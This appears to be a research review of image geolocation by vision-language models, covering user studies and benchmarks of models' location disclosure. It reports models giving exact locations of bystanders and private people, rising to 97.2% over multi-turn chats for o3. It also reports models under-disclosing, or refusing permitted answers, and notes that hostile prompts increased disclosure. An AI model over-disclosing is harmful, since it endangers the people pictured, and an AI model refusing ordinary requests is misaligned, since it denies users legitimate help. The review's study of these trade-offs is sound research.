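The distance matters because a chatbot can name the user's home town without using the picture. In an example with invented numbers, a model that uses the picture might name the right town half the time, wherever the photograph was taken, while one that only repeats the user's network location might be right for 80% of photographs taken near home and 0.1% of those taken elsewhere. A correct answer near home would then slightly favour the network as the explanation (by 80 to 50), but a correct answer far from home would favour the picture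 by 500 to 1. The same reasoning applies to secret tracking, since a phone's current position doesn't show where a photograph from an old trip was taken.

Willison ran a version of this test with screenshots of photographs from rural Madagascar and Buenos Aires, and o3 gave convincing answers for both. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, ran a stricter test. He re-saved screenshots in a paint program and flipped them horizontally to make them harder to match with Street View. All but the first were personal photographs that were not online, and only one picture came from within a thousand miles of where he was. He also used Piper's long prompt, which told o3 to ignore metadata and the IP address.

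| Picture | True place | o3's first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, featureless plain | Near the Texas–New Mexico border | The right region, then a point about 110 miles away |
| Rocks with the flag of an imaginary country | Near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep |
| Student room | Rohnert Park, California | Columbus, Ohio, offered only as a typical example |
| Close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | Pacific Northwest of the United States |
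| Close-up of a brown river | The Mekong in Thailand | The Ganges in India |
| House | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

o3's answer for Nepal is hard to explain unless it used the picture. The misses also suggest that it wasn't reading metadata, because coordinates in the files would have let it place the house correctly. Alexander looked up the Minnesota street that o3 had named and found it uncannily like his old neighbourhood. For the river, o3 had ranked the Mekong fourth, partly because upstream dams had recently changed the colour of the water. When he told it that the photograph was from 2008, it put the Mekong first, though in the wrong country. o3 is now an old model, so these misses are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

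Even the success in Nepal may be partly due to the place being famous, since Gorak Shep is on the main trekking route to Everest. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* discusses a reader's theory that o3 is best at tourist spots. The theory fits o3's guesses for a later picture of Mount Olympus, in Greece, which it ranked third, behind more popular mountains.

### Which stories spread

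A controlled test can show that a model can locate a photograph from its visible content, but a collection of case reports can't show how often it succeeds. Suppose that 10,000 people each try one photograph and the model gets 10% of them exactly right. If people publicly post one in ten of the successes but only one in a hundred of the failures, readers will see 100 successes and 90 failures, and the model will seem to be right 53% of the time.

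TechRadar, PetaPixel and Alexander all reported the chatbots' failures, which makes their tests more informative than a single viral post. But each used only a handful of photographs, which they chose themselves.

Complaints are similarly selective. People post on a forum when a chatbot names their own town, but not when it suggests a shop 300 miles away, so some of the reports could be coincidences. OpenAI's statements about IP addresses make coincidence unlikely as a general explanation, but don't rule it out in any one case.

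The same selection affects reactions. Someone who finds a correct guess unremarkable has little reason to post about it, so the delight and alarm expressed online in April 2025 can't show how surprised or uncomfortable most users would be.

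## User studies of reactions to an inferred location

Interviews and surveys capture ordinary reactions better than public posts do, because they also include people who found a model's answers unremarkable. Only a few such studies cover locations inferred from people's own pictures. Research on what models infer from chats and phone data can fill some of the gaps.

### Two weeks with an app that looks for locations

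In *Raising Awareness of Location Information Vulnerabilities in Social Media Photos using LLMs*, Ma, Sarsenbayeva and colleagues (2025) gave 19 people an iPhone app that checks photographs for clues to where they were taken. The participants used it daily for two weeks, preferably on pictures they had posted or meant to post, and then discussed it in an interview.

The app searched the picture for text and drew a red box around any it found. It also sent the picture to OpenAI's GPT-4 and asked where it was taken. If GPT-4 identified a landmark or another recognisable place, the app displayed a warning to post the picture only after leaving the area. Users could then blur or crop the picture, or cover parts of it with a sticker, and run the checks again.

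Participants checked 682 photographs, about 36 each, and the app flagged 54.7% of them.

| What the app found | Share of flagged photographs | Share of all photographs (about) |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 51.5% | 28% |
| Landmark or other place only | 21.4% | 12% |
| Both | 27.1% | 15% |

These figures don't mean that a model could locate more than half of the photographs. The text reader picks up any writing, so a slogan on a T-shirt can trigger a flag as easily as a road name. The GPT-4 check found a recognisable place in only about 27% of the photographs. Some of those answers may have been wrong, and the researchers couldn't check them against the true locations because they hadn't stored the pictures or their GPS coordinates. An unflagged photograph wasn't necessarily safe either, because newer models can often locate a street that has no landmark or text in it.

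### Surprise, caution and confidence

Fourteen of the 19 participants expressed surprise at what the app could work out. One had thought all mountains looked the same until the app named the city where she had photographed one. Another was shocked when the app identified a university from a picture taken in a lecture hall with only a small university emblem in the corner.

The emblem is a strong clue because only one university uses it. The participant seems to have judged it by its size and the lack of a name beside it. People who judge clues this way will underestimate small, distinctive details and may worry too much about large, common ones.

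None of the prepared interview questions asked about surprise, so participants probably brought it up themselves. This makes the finding of surprise more convincing than the findings about behaviour, which came partly from leading questions. The interviewers asked whether people had become more cautious, for instance, and asked for an example of a photograph they had decided not to share after using the app.

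Ten participants said they intended to change how they took or shared photographs. One had begun to point the camera away from street names and bus stops. Another guessed what a picture would reveal, then checked with the app. Seven said they would think again before posting. Four had noticed less obvious clues, such as the name of a foreign phone network at the top of a screenshot, which can reveal the country someone is visiting.

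Three participants felt freer to share because they expected the app to catch what they missed. One of them, the woman with the mountain photograph, had called the app's answer unbelievable. So people who are startled by a model's ability don't always want to post less.

Some participants cared less than others about the app's findings. Three said they already knew what their posts revealed and were not very concerned. Five liked to tag their location when they travelled or ate out, partly to keep a record of their lives. Three would share a city or country but not the exact spot. One of these three was more worried if the place in the photograph was close to where he was at the time.

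Fourteen participants did not trust institutions, especially large technology companies, with their location data. This concern differs from surprise at what a photograph shows. A person may not mind that a model can recognise a restaurant but still object to a company storing a list of every restaurant they visit.

### Warnings and edits

Nine participants had mixed views on privacy warnings. One thought people need to see them repeatedly, while another found that repeated warnings became numbing. The second participant said they might ignore a warning about a home's layout but would pay attention to one about a home address. Others wanted warnings that explained the possible consequences or suited the situation.

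The app's warning gave the same advice, to post later, whenever it found a landmark, whether that was a famous bridge photographed on holiday or a recognisable building outside someone's bedroom window. Posting later helps to hide where someone is now, but not where they live.

Ten participants talked about the conflict between protecting their privacy and sharing an attractive picture. One was now willing to share less appealing photographs if they were safer. Another found it hard to hide the location without spoiling a picture when most of it showed an identifiable place. A third used Instagram captions with a solid background to cover whatever she wanted to hide.

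Monteiro, Wu and Das (2025), in *Imago Obscura*, found similar reactions to a photo editor that used GPT-4o to point out privacy risks, including clues to location. The editor could blur, remove or replace the details it flagged. Fifteen people each brought two photographs they had posted and two they had held back because of privacy concerns. Some of the clues the editor found surprised participants, such as a logo, a building and the flags of places they had visited.

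Participants rated the privacy risk of each photograph before and after using the editor. On a five-point scale, the average rating fell by 2.26 points for photographs they had held back and by 0.13 for those they had posted, though the smaller drop could be due to chance. One participant said that being able to choose what to cover made her more comfortable about posting pictures she had withheld. Participants had picked the withheld pictures because they were worried about them, so the ratings for those pictures had more room to fall. But the result fits with the three people in Ma and colleagues' study who felt freer to share. Pointing out a risk may encourage posting if the same tool offers a way to reduce it.

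People must find the remedy acceptable, however well it hides a location. One participant thought replacing a person with an avatar looked cheesy, and another described a trade-off between privacy and an authentic picture.

### How people think a model finds the place

An app that marks a road name in red shows its user at least one possible clue, but a chatbot may name a place without explaining how it inferred it. *Through Their Eyes* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China, mostly students, about what VLMs could infer from the videos these people posted. Fourteen talked about location or activities, and nine described cases in which a model had inferred a location directly.

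Many of the participants' explanations involved visible clues, including billboards, a local snack and a festival particular to one participant's home town. One participant was "dumbfounded" when a model identified their street from a photograph of a pigeon. Another said a model had named the right province but the wrong city, and a third thought a model would need a landmark or a road name to be accurate.

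Some participants suspected that models used more than the picture. One had uploaded only a photograph of themselves, but the model's reasoning text included their name and where the photograph was taken. They wondered whether the model could read their photo album. Another participant thought a model might collect similar videos posted on the social media apps Xiaohongshu and Douyin. A third knew that photographs can contain GPS coordinates but doubted that Doubao, the Chinese chatbot they used, relied on them.

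Such a suspicion can be reasonable. An ordinary portrait doesn't contain a person's name, so the name probably came from somewhere else, such as the account or the file. The location could have come from the same source or from the background of the picture. The interview doesn't show which, and the participant probably couldn't have found out without the kind of test that Willison and Alexander ran on o3.

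People's beliefs about how a model infers their location can affect how they protect themselves. Seven participants altered their content before sharing it, for example by blurring road signs or cutting out sensitive audio. The participant who suspected that the model could read their photo album also managed camera permissions and cleared their data history. If the model had inferred the location from the photo's background, changing the permissions would not have helped.

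Ten participants limited what they filmed or posted. Four doubted that their precautions would work against advanced AI, and two valued theirs partly for psychological comfort. Eight feared that strangers could identify them or publish their private details, and three linked location inference to their physical safety.

Wrong answers also caused mixed feelings. One participant worried that a video near Batu Caves, a temple site in Malaysia, would lead a model to draw false conclusions about their ethnicity and religion. The same person pointed out that a model's mistake about a landmark could protect their privacy.

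These accounts depend on memory, and nobody checked the models' inputs or outputs. The researchers also warn that participants may have given answers they thought were expected.

### What the measurements show

*The Pervasive Blind Spot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), by a team that includes several of the same researchers, provides some measurements to compare with these impressions. The team collected 508 everyday videos from 58 people in China, and asked models and 60 human participants to infer seven facts about the person who made each video. One was location, meaning where the person lived, which may not be where they filmed the video.

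Both people and models could answer "unknown", and the accuracy figures exclude those answers. The last column below is the product of the other two, which estimates the share of all videos for which each gave the right answer.

| Who guessed | Gave an answer | Right when answering | Right across all videos (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 29.6% | 45.1% | 13% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 74.3% | 37.3% | 28% |
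| People | 67.3% | 31.1% | 21% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.3% | 25.2% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.9% | 16.7% | 5% |

The location results only partly support the paper's description of the models' abilities as superhuman. The most accurate model gave an answer for fewer than a third of the videos. Qwen-VL-Max did better than people on both measures, though not by a wide margin, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on both. Newer models would probably do better.

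The interviewees' stories make models seem more reliable than this. Part of the reason may be that it's easier to identify a street than to work out where someone lives. Another is probably that people remember a correct street name better than a vague answer.

The measurements also show why asking a model how it inferred a location may not help. The researchers had a model estimate how much each type of object had contributed to its answer, then hid objects of that type and ran the test again. For location, the correlation between the estimated contribution and the measured effect was 0.17, too weak to distinguish from zero. The model estimated the contribution of mobile phones at 92.9%, yet hiding them raised its accuracy by 8.6 percentage points. A user who covered the phone because of that estimate could make the location easier to infer.

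The researchers interviewed the 60 people who had guessed. Many understood that viewers could combine small details from their own posts. Some had stopped posting or become selective about what they shared. One knew that their videos exposed their school but thought the impact was too small for them to need protection.

### Surprise and intrusion in chat histories

None of these studies asked people to rate a series of inferred locations, so they can't show which inferences cause discomfort. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) collected such ratings for other kinds of inferences in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* They recruited 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States and built a tool that makes inferences about a person from their exported chats. For example, it might infer that someone who asks for help with a sick note feels under pressure at work.

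Each participant was meant to rate 12 inferences: six they chose because these stood out to them, and six the tool added because it classified them as especially sensitive. One participant had only 11, so there were 215 in total. Participants rated each inference from 1 to 5 on scales that included comfort, surprise, intrusiveness, accuracy and usefulness.

The mean comfort rating was 4.0. On a mood questionnaire afterwards, participants rated "interested" 4.33 on average and "afraid" 1.72. One participant compared the tool to a journal that revealed patterns in their own chats that they wouldn't have noticed.

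Comfort was much lower for some inferences than for others:

| How participants rated the inference | Number | Mean comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest on both surprise and intrusiveness | 82 | 4.82 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Both intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

Surprise therefore seems to make an intrusive inference considerably worse. When an inference was only intrusive, participants objected to what the system had inferred, but when it was also surprising, they objected to how the system could have inferred it. Fifteen of the 18 participants raised this second concern. One participant, who read that she might be socially isolated, hadn't expected the system to be able to work this out from her chats, though she didn't dispute the conclusion or regret anything she had written.

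Errors could also make participants uncomfortable. Participants gave low comfort ratings to 22 inferences they considered inaccurate and to 15 they considered accurate. In one error, the tool treated a detail from a job advertisement as a fact about the person who had pasted it in. Another participant agreed with a conclusion about her planning habits but couldn't see why the system needed to infer it.

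Comfort also varied with who would use the inference, averaging 3.75 for the AI platform, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that could act on the person's behalf. The questions gave each recipient a different purpose, such as improving conversations or targeting advertisements, so the ratings don't show how much of the difference came from the recipient rather than the purpose.

### Inferences from phone data

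*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study of 465 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants installed an app called PRIVA-SEE and gave it access to their contacts, calendar, current location and at least ten photographs. Two open models then looked for sensitive facts, and the app showed each participant five inferences.

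Participants rated how accurate each inference was, how comfortable they were with it and how much it surprised them. They then saw the model's stated reasons and rated those as well. They considered 48.8% of the inferences completely accurate and another 16.7% somewhat accurate.

People were somewhat or very comfortable with 66% of the app's accurate inferences, compared with 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. The overall correlation between accuracy and comfort was weak (0.26), so accuracy explains only a small part of the variation in comfort. When an accurate inference made people uncomfortable, they described the information as sensitive or private in 65.3% of their explanations. Some of those who were comfortable said the information was obvious or already public, such as a job listed on LinkedIn.

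Participants also rated how willing they were to share four kinds of data with a social media company, before and after using the app. Willingness fell for all four, most for the camera roll and least for contacts, which people had been reluctant to share from the start. The drop was largest among those who saw inferences that were both accurate and uncomfortable. In written answers, 52% said they would change how they granted permissions and 28% said they wouldn't, some because they were already careful. Thirteen people said they were now more comfortable sharing data.

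People were comfortable with most of the accurate inferences but less willing to share their data afterwards, perhaps because the two questions involve different recipients. A participant may not mind reading an accurate conclusion in a research app that promises to delete it, yet may not want a social media company to draw the same conclusion. The ratings of advertisers in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* fit this explanation.

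### How far these findings apply to photographs

Location was the most common subject of the PRIVA-SEE inferences (24.7%), but the study was not a test of image geolocation, because the app received the phone's current location directly and could also use area codes in the contact list. Location data was the source mentioned most often in the models' stated reasons (36.3%), and photographs were mentioned least often (15.1%). A participant who saw their neighbourhood named may well have been reacting to an inference from their GPS coordinates.

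The chat study is further removed from location inference, because its tool sorted inferences into identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals, with no category for location. A stranger can turn up at an address, so an accurate location may also frighten people in a way that most accurate statements about their character don't.

For the same reason, the link between accuracy and comfort may not hold for places. People dislike being misdescribed, but a wrong address isn't unflattering and may even be a relief. The participant who worried about Batu Caves disliked the idea of a false profile but also saw how a wrong place could protect them.

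The question of how a system could have known seems more likely to carry over. The woman with the mountain photograph and the participant who suspected that a chatbot was reading their photo album both reacted to an answer they couldn't explain. Photographs may even make such reactions more common, because people choose the words in a message but often don't notice what is in the background of a photograph they take.

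### What the study designs can show

| Study | People | What they reacted to | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 19 iPhone users, mostly in their twenties | Text and places in their own photographs | Interviews after two weeks |
| *Imago Obscura* | 15 people aged 18 to 31 | Privacy risks in four of their own photographs | Ratings before and after, and interviews |
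| *Through Their Eyes* | 17 people in China, mostly students | Inferences they remembered or imagined | Interviews |
| *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* | 18 regular ChatGPT users | Conclusions from their own chats | Ratings and interviews |
| Radway and colleagues | 465 people in the United States | Five conclusions from their phone data | Ratings before and after, and written answers |

Four of the five samples are too small to estimate how common a reaction is. Even if Ma and colleagues had chosen their 19 participants at random, 14 surprised people would be compatible with a true rate from about 49% to 91%. The count also includes only those who mentioned surprise, so the other five may have felt it too.

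The participants weren't randomly selected either. Ma and colleagues recruited through a university notice board and required people to post photographs at least once a week. Fifteen of the 19 were women, and earlier research suggests that women tend to worry more about sharing personal information online. The PRIVA-SEE study may instead have selected people who worry less, because about half of the eligible people didn't agree to take part, and those who did had to give an unfamiliar app access to their phones. Their scores on a standard questionnaire about privacy concern were similar to those in earlier studies, which is somewhat reassuring.

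Several of the tools also encouraged people to think about risk. Ma and colleagues' app labelled text an "Information Leak". PRIVA-SEE prioritised photographs from folders with names like "private" or "secret", then selected the inferences most likely to be sensitive, specific and accurate. Someone who asks a chatbot about a holiday picture sees no such label and usually wants to know the answer, so they could find a place name useful even if it would seem like a leak in the app.

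None of the four studies that showed people a tool's findings had a control group. In the PRIVA-SEE study, for example, participants spent about half an hour reading about sensitive data before they answered the permission questions again. That alone could have made them more cautious, whatever the app inferred. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving some participants the same app and explanations but no inferences. Radway and colleagues also acknowledge that participants may have exaggerated their concern to please the researchers.

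The studies also mostly recorded intentions. Ma and colleagues didn't track what people posted, and they note that two weeks is unlikely to produce lasting changes in behaviour. Someone who says they will think twice about posting may do so for a week and then forget. So there is much stronger evidence that people intend to be more careful than that they become so.

### How curiosity and alarm can both be typical

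The chat study's comfort ratings averaged 4.0 across inferences, but 14 of the 18 participants gave at least one inference a 1 or 2. These low ratings may explain why people described shock in interviews despite the average.

Participants were comfortable with most inferences, but it is unsurprising that most participants were uncomfortable with at least one, since each saw 12. At least 37 of the 215 inferences, or 17%, received a rating low enough to indicate discomfort. If each inference had a 17% chance of making a participant uncomfortable, about 90% of participants would be uncomfortable with at least one. The actual figure was 78%, probably because some people were uncomfortable several times and others never.

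The same reasoning applies to Ma and colleagues' app. If only one photograph in 20 produced a startling answer, someone who checked 36 photographs would have an 84% chance of seeing at least one such answer. In an interview two weeks later, they would probably talk about that photograph and not the other 35.

One participant in the chat study reported both interest and distress. She traced the distress to a single inference about her perseverance while she was caring for someone and studying. It brought back painful memories, and she was also taken aback by how much she had told OpenAI.

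People may find it less disturbing for a chatbot to name the street in a photograph once they have seen it happen often. In the chat study, intrusive inferences that people had expected made them much less uncomfortable than those that surprised them, and the same may be true of locations. That reactions would soften over time is still a guess, because the study compared ratings of different inferences at one time and did not follow the same people over several years. Even if people did become more comfortable, they would be no safer, since a stranger could still use the photograph to find them.

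## Comparisons of what models disclose with what people find proper

People's reactions to an inferred location don't settle how much a model should say, because the person asking may not be the person in the picture. Suppose one photograph shows a tourist in front of a famous tower, and another shows a person at the window of a flat with a recognisable street behind. A good model could locate both exactly. Most people would probably let it name the tower, but far fewer would want it to give the flat's address to anyone who uploads the picture.

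The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains the difference. It holds that sharing information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which someone first gave it. Whether a location is private therefore depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, how precise it is and on what terms the sender shared it. The tourist chose the tower as a backdrop to show where they were, but the person at the window meant to share a picture of themselves and revealed their address by accident. It would be proper for a friend coming to dinner to have that address, but not for a stranger.

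A model usually sees only a picture and a question, so it has to guess most of this.

### A limit set in advance

A model does not have to guess how much location detail is proper if someone sets the limit beforehand. *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models* (Mendes, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced GPTGeoChat, a collection of 1,000 conversations between in-house annotators and OpenAI's GPT-4V about where pictures were taken. The collection records how precise a location each turn revealed. The researchers then tested whether other models could tell when a conversation had revealed too much.

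For countries and cities, commercial models given only instructions did about as well as models with special training. For finer details, such as the name of a restaurant or building, special training seemed necessary. This is unfortunate because these details matter most to someone who doesn't want to be found.

A dating service could use such a limit to stop users from learning more than each other's city. But the same limit applies to every picture, so it would hide the name of the famous tower as well as the address of the flat.

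### How annotators judged 1,200 photographs

Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, tested whether models adjust their answers to suit the picture. They used a small VLM to search more than 100,000 images from public collections, including GPTGeoChat, for people, sensitive events, personal details or private spaces. They then checked the selected images by hand and kept 1,200, favouring difficult cases such as lesser-known landmarks and small street signs in the background.

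In 30.8% of the photographs, the main sensitive feature was a bystander in the background, and in another 30.3% it was someone who happened to be in the foreground. Posed portraits made up 15.0% and sensitive events 10.6%. Home interiors made up only 0.2%, or two or three photographs. The test therefore contains almost no pictures like the one of the person at the window, which is perhaps the clearest case for withholding the location, and a model's score mostly reflects how it handles photographs of people in public places.

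Annotators answered six questions about each photograph:

- How recognisable is the place?
- Did the photographer want to capture the place?
- Did the photographer want to capture an activity or object?
- Are there people, and is a face clearly visible?
- Were those people with the photographer?
- Did the photographer probably overlook clues to the location?

They then chose whether a model should disclose the exact location, only the country or city, or nothing as precise as a country. The researchers gave them written guidelines to withhold the location by default for homes, children, religious gatherings, politically sensitive events and unlawful acts. The researchers based these defaults partly on European data protection law, an American law on children's privacy and a United Nations human rights treaty.

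After training, two annotators judged the same 200 photographs. Their agreement on the right level was 0.83 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had to settle disagreements on 39 of the photographs.

### Whose norms these are

The annotators had neither taken the photographs nor appeared in them, so they had to guess what the photographer had meant to share. Yang and colleagues defend using outside annotators by arguing that a model is in the same position. They add that photographers often forget about bystanders and underestimate what small clues reveal, so even a photographer's real wishes would be an incomplete guide.

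This is a sensible target for a model that knows nothing else. It is weaker evidence of what people find proper, because nobody asked the people in the pictures. For instance, some of the iPhone users Ma and colleagues interviewed would share their city but not their exact location, and an outsider can't see that preference in a photograph.

High agreement between annotators doesn't show that the public shares these norms either. Two annotators who have both read that a model should withhold the location when a photo shows a child will agree about a picture of a child in front of the famous tower, though many parents might see no harm in naming the tower. Yang and colleagues don't report the annotators' ages, countries or backgrounds, and they acknowledge that expectations may differ between cultures. A fuller test would compare how photographers, the people they photographed and strangers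 answer the same questions.

### How often models said too much or too little

Yang and colleagues asked 14 models from 2024 and 2025 where each photograph was taken. The prompt asked for whatever level of detail the model thought most appropriate to disclose, which at least hinted that discretion might be appropriate. Over-disclosure means answering more precisely than the annotators thought right, and under-disclosure means answering less precisely.

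The table gives results for seven of the models. The last two rows show what a system would score if it always gave the same kind of answer. They use the label counts from *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, for which Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had access to 1,198 of the photographs: 485 marked for no location, 240 for country or city, and 473 for the exact location.

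| Model | Matched annotators | Said more | Said less |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 49.7% | 38.9% | 11.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.3% | 11.5% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 48.5% | 29.5% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5% | 45.6% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 47.5% | 44.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 47.6% | 7.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.2% | 34.0% | 22.8% |
| Always refusing | 40.5% | 0% | 59.5% |
| Always giving an exact place | 39.5% | 60.5% | 0% |

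No model matched the annotators on even half of the photographs, and the best was only about nine percentage points ahead of a system that refuses every request. The ranking of the top models isn't reliable. In three repeat runs, o3 averaged 44.4% and GPT-4.1-mini averaged 50.2%.

Models with similar scores also made opposite errors. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly erred by saying too little, and o3 by saying too much. Among photographs for which the annotators wanted no location disclosed, Claude Sonnet 4 named at least a country for 20.4% and GPT-5 for 83.5%. Claude's caution also meant that it located fewer photographs accurately. It placed 12.9% of all the photographs within 25 km of where they were taken, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5.

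The over-disclosure figures count even an answer that names only the country of a photograph marked for no location, although "France" would rarely help anyone find a person. Judging by the average size of GPT-5's errors, about 43% of its excessive answers gave an exact place where the annotators wanted no location, and the other 57% were one level too precise.

The test records an exact disclosure when a model confidently names a street, even if the street is wrong. GPT-5 placed only 28.7% of the photographs within 1 km, so the rates measure how much the models said about location, which is more than they actually revealed. A wrong address can still harm the people who live there.

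When asked a single question, o3 gave an exact place for 34.7% of the photographs whose photographer apparently hadn't meant to show the location. In conversations of several turns, the share rose to 97.2%.

### Faces, intentions and instructions

Yang and colleagues compared five OpenAI models with human annotators and found that they differed most in how they responded to visible faces and the photographer's apparent intention. The annotators withheld the location much more often when a face was visible or when the photographer didn't seem to be showing the place. The models also became more cautious, but only modestly. On these photographs, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3 revealed too much far more often than too little. On photographs with no visible face, or with an obvious intention to show the place, all five models more often revealed too little.

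Some models may have missed the faces. When asked whether a photograph contained people and a clear face, o3 chose the right option 59.0% of the time and GPT-5 did so 86.7% of the time. GPT-5 still over-disclosed more than o3, so noticing a face evidently isn't enough to prevent over-disclosure.

These features matter partly because of the guidelines, which instructed annotators to be more careful with recognisable people and more generous when the photographer wanted to capture the place. The annotators' labels were therefore bound to reflect both. The models had no such instructions for the question about how much to say.

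In a multiple-choice version, GPT-5 picked the annotators' level 49.0% of the time without guidance, 54.8% with the guidelines for that question, and 64.7% when it also answered the other six questions. But the level it picked matched the level of its ordinary answer for only 38% of the photographs. A model can apparently identify what would be proper, at least with help, and still answer differently.

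### Steering a model towards the right level

Chen and colleagues tried to close this gap in October 2026 by changing a model's internal numbers while it answers. They used four small open models and split the photographs into 717 for building the method, 238 for adjusting it and 243 for the final test.

The method first decides how much the model should say. It does so from the model's hidden state, the list of internal numbers it has computed just before writing its first word. The researchers averaged these lists for each of the annotators' three levels and found a direction, a, that runs roughly from "exact place" through "country or city" to "no location". For a new photograph with hidden state h, the score is

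score = (h − average h) · a

The model should withhold the location when the score is high and may give it exactly when the score is low. Two cut-off values separate the levels.

The next step changes the answer. The researchers averaged the hidden states that occurred while the model wrote answers at each level. Subtracting the average for country-or-city answers from the average for refusals gives a vector v that points towards saying less. A similar subtraction gives one that points towards saying more. As the model writes each word fragment, the program replaces its hidden state with

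h + α · v

where α sets the strength of the push. If the score calls for a country or city, the program leaves the model alone.

| Model | Matched annotators | Said more | Said less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 39.9% → 54.1% | 23.0% → 16.9% | 37.0% → 28.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 47.3% → 58.5% | 43.6% → 30.7% | 9.1% → 10.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 38.7% → 54.3% | 40.7% → 28.0% | 20.6% → 17.7% |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 33.0% → 54.1% | 26.2% → 18.8% | 40.8% → 27.1% |

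Agreement with the annotators rose by 11 to 21 percentage points. The gain is substantial because three of the four unmodified models had done no better than always refusing, which would score 40.3% on these 243 photographs. The models' responses still differed from the annotators' judgments on more than 40% of the photographs.

The method interfered little with legitimate requests, by the two measures that Chen and colleagues used. Answers that said too little became rarer for three models and rose by 1.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B, or about four photographs. On general tests of picture understanding, the loss was under 3 points in 11 of 12 comparisons and 4.3 points in the other. Putting a written privacy policy in the prompt instead cut Llama's over-disclosure to 23.9% but nearly doubled its under-disclosure, to 40.7%. Neither measure involves real requests, so the study can't show how often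 the method would frustrate an investigator or someone sorting family pictures.

Qwen3.5-4B did better with a simpler method, in which the researchers kept the score but told the model in words which level to use. Agreement reached 65.4%, compared with 58.5% for steering. The other three models did worse with written instructions. If larger models follow instructions at least as well as Qwen3.5-4B, choosing the right level may be more useful than steering.

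The researchers also tried the method on the Californian photographs from *Doxing via the Lens*, many of which show private homes. They assigned the proper levels themselves, using that collection's risk categories, and rebuilt the vectors from its pictures. Agreement improved for all four models but reached at most 44.0%. Always refusing would have scored about 64%, because the proper response to 65 of the 101 test photographs was to give no location. Even after steering, the models named at least a country for 46% to 75% of those sensitive photographs, so the method was least adequate for pictures like the one at the window.

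Hostile prompts led most of the models that Yang and colleagues tested to disclose more, and they also weakened the steering method.

### Refuse, judge the context or answer freely

The main argument for refusing precise answers about private people is the risk to them. *Nowhere to Hide?* (February 2026), by the campaign group Privacy International, warns of covert surveillance, doxxing (publishing someone's private details), discriminatory policing and profiling, and companies making money from the locations they infer. The group also fears that people will speak and assemble less freely if any picture can reveal where they were. The report, from a project funded by the UK's AI Security Institute, calls attention to gaps in accountability and the need for consistent rules. Privacy International accepts that geolocation may help robotics and investigative journalism.

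People who think models should answer location questions freely give more weight to the beneficial uses. Investigators need to match a photo to an exact location before they can publish. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* lists disaster response, navigation and geography teaching among the benefits. Families may want to know where a grandparent's picture was taken. A refusal by one company also does little to stop a determined stalker, who can run an open-weight model without safeguards, though it may stop someone acting on impulse.

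Yang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues take the position between these two: the model should say more or less depending on the picture.

An invented calculation shows why the picture matters so much. Suppose 10,000 people ask where the photograph at the window was taken, and ten of them want to harm the person in it. Refusing everyone denies an answer to 9,990 harmless users, which is worthwhile if one harmful answer is worse than 999 needless refusals. That is easy to believe when the answer reveals where someone lives. If they asked about the photograph of the tower instead, the ten would learn almost nothing, since anyone could recognise the tower and the tourist has probably left.

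### "It's my own photograph"

A user might say that they are the person at the window. If this is true, the exact answer is proper, because it only tells the user where they have been. But a stalker can make the same claim. Once people know that the claim gets an exact answer, honest and dishonest users will make it equally often, so its likelihood ratio will be about 1 and it will be almost no evidence of who the user is.

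A model that always refuses to say where a photograph was taken would protect the person in it, but would also refuse the photograph's real owner. An owner who has the original file from a phone can often read the coordinates from the metadata, and may well remember the place anyway. A scanned print has no coordinates, and its owner may have inherited it from someone who can no longer be asked. Refusal therefore most affects people with old photographs, even though locating these is often the least dangerous because the people who lived there moved out long ago.

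A model that answers freely serves the owner and the stalker equally well.

A model that judges by context can compromise, for example by naming the city but withholding the street. This might satisfy the owner of an old holiday picture, and the model could be more precise if the cars and clothes suggest that the photograph is fifty years old. But somebody who has fled a violent partner may need to keep even the city secret. The annotators' labels offer little help here, since Yang and colleagues assumed that the person asking was a third party and didn't test how the answer should change if that person claimed to own the photograph.

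Protest photographs pose a different difficulty, because a journalist checking a report of police violence may need the location, and so may an official trying to identify the protesters. Yang and colleagues use a picture of a political protest at the Ukrainian parliament as an example of a location that a model should withhold to protect the people taking part. Withholding it would do little to protect them, because an official in Kyiv would recognise the parliament. If the protest were on an ordinary side street, withholding the location would protect them more but also hinder the journalist more.

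### What a provider's rules require

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, contain no specific rule about working out where a photograph was taken. They prohibit attempts to compromise other people's privacy, including using the service to monitor or profile individuals, or to distribute their private information without authorisation. They also ban facial recognition databases built without consent. Police and intelligence agencies need OpenAI's approval to use its services for their work.

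These rules depend mainly on what the user is trying to do. They clearly allow asking about the tower and forbid asking about the flat in order to follow its occupant. They don't state how precisely a model should answer when it can't tell why somebody is asking, as is usual. OpenAI can suspend a user who breaks the rules, but by then the user may already have the address.

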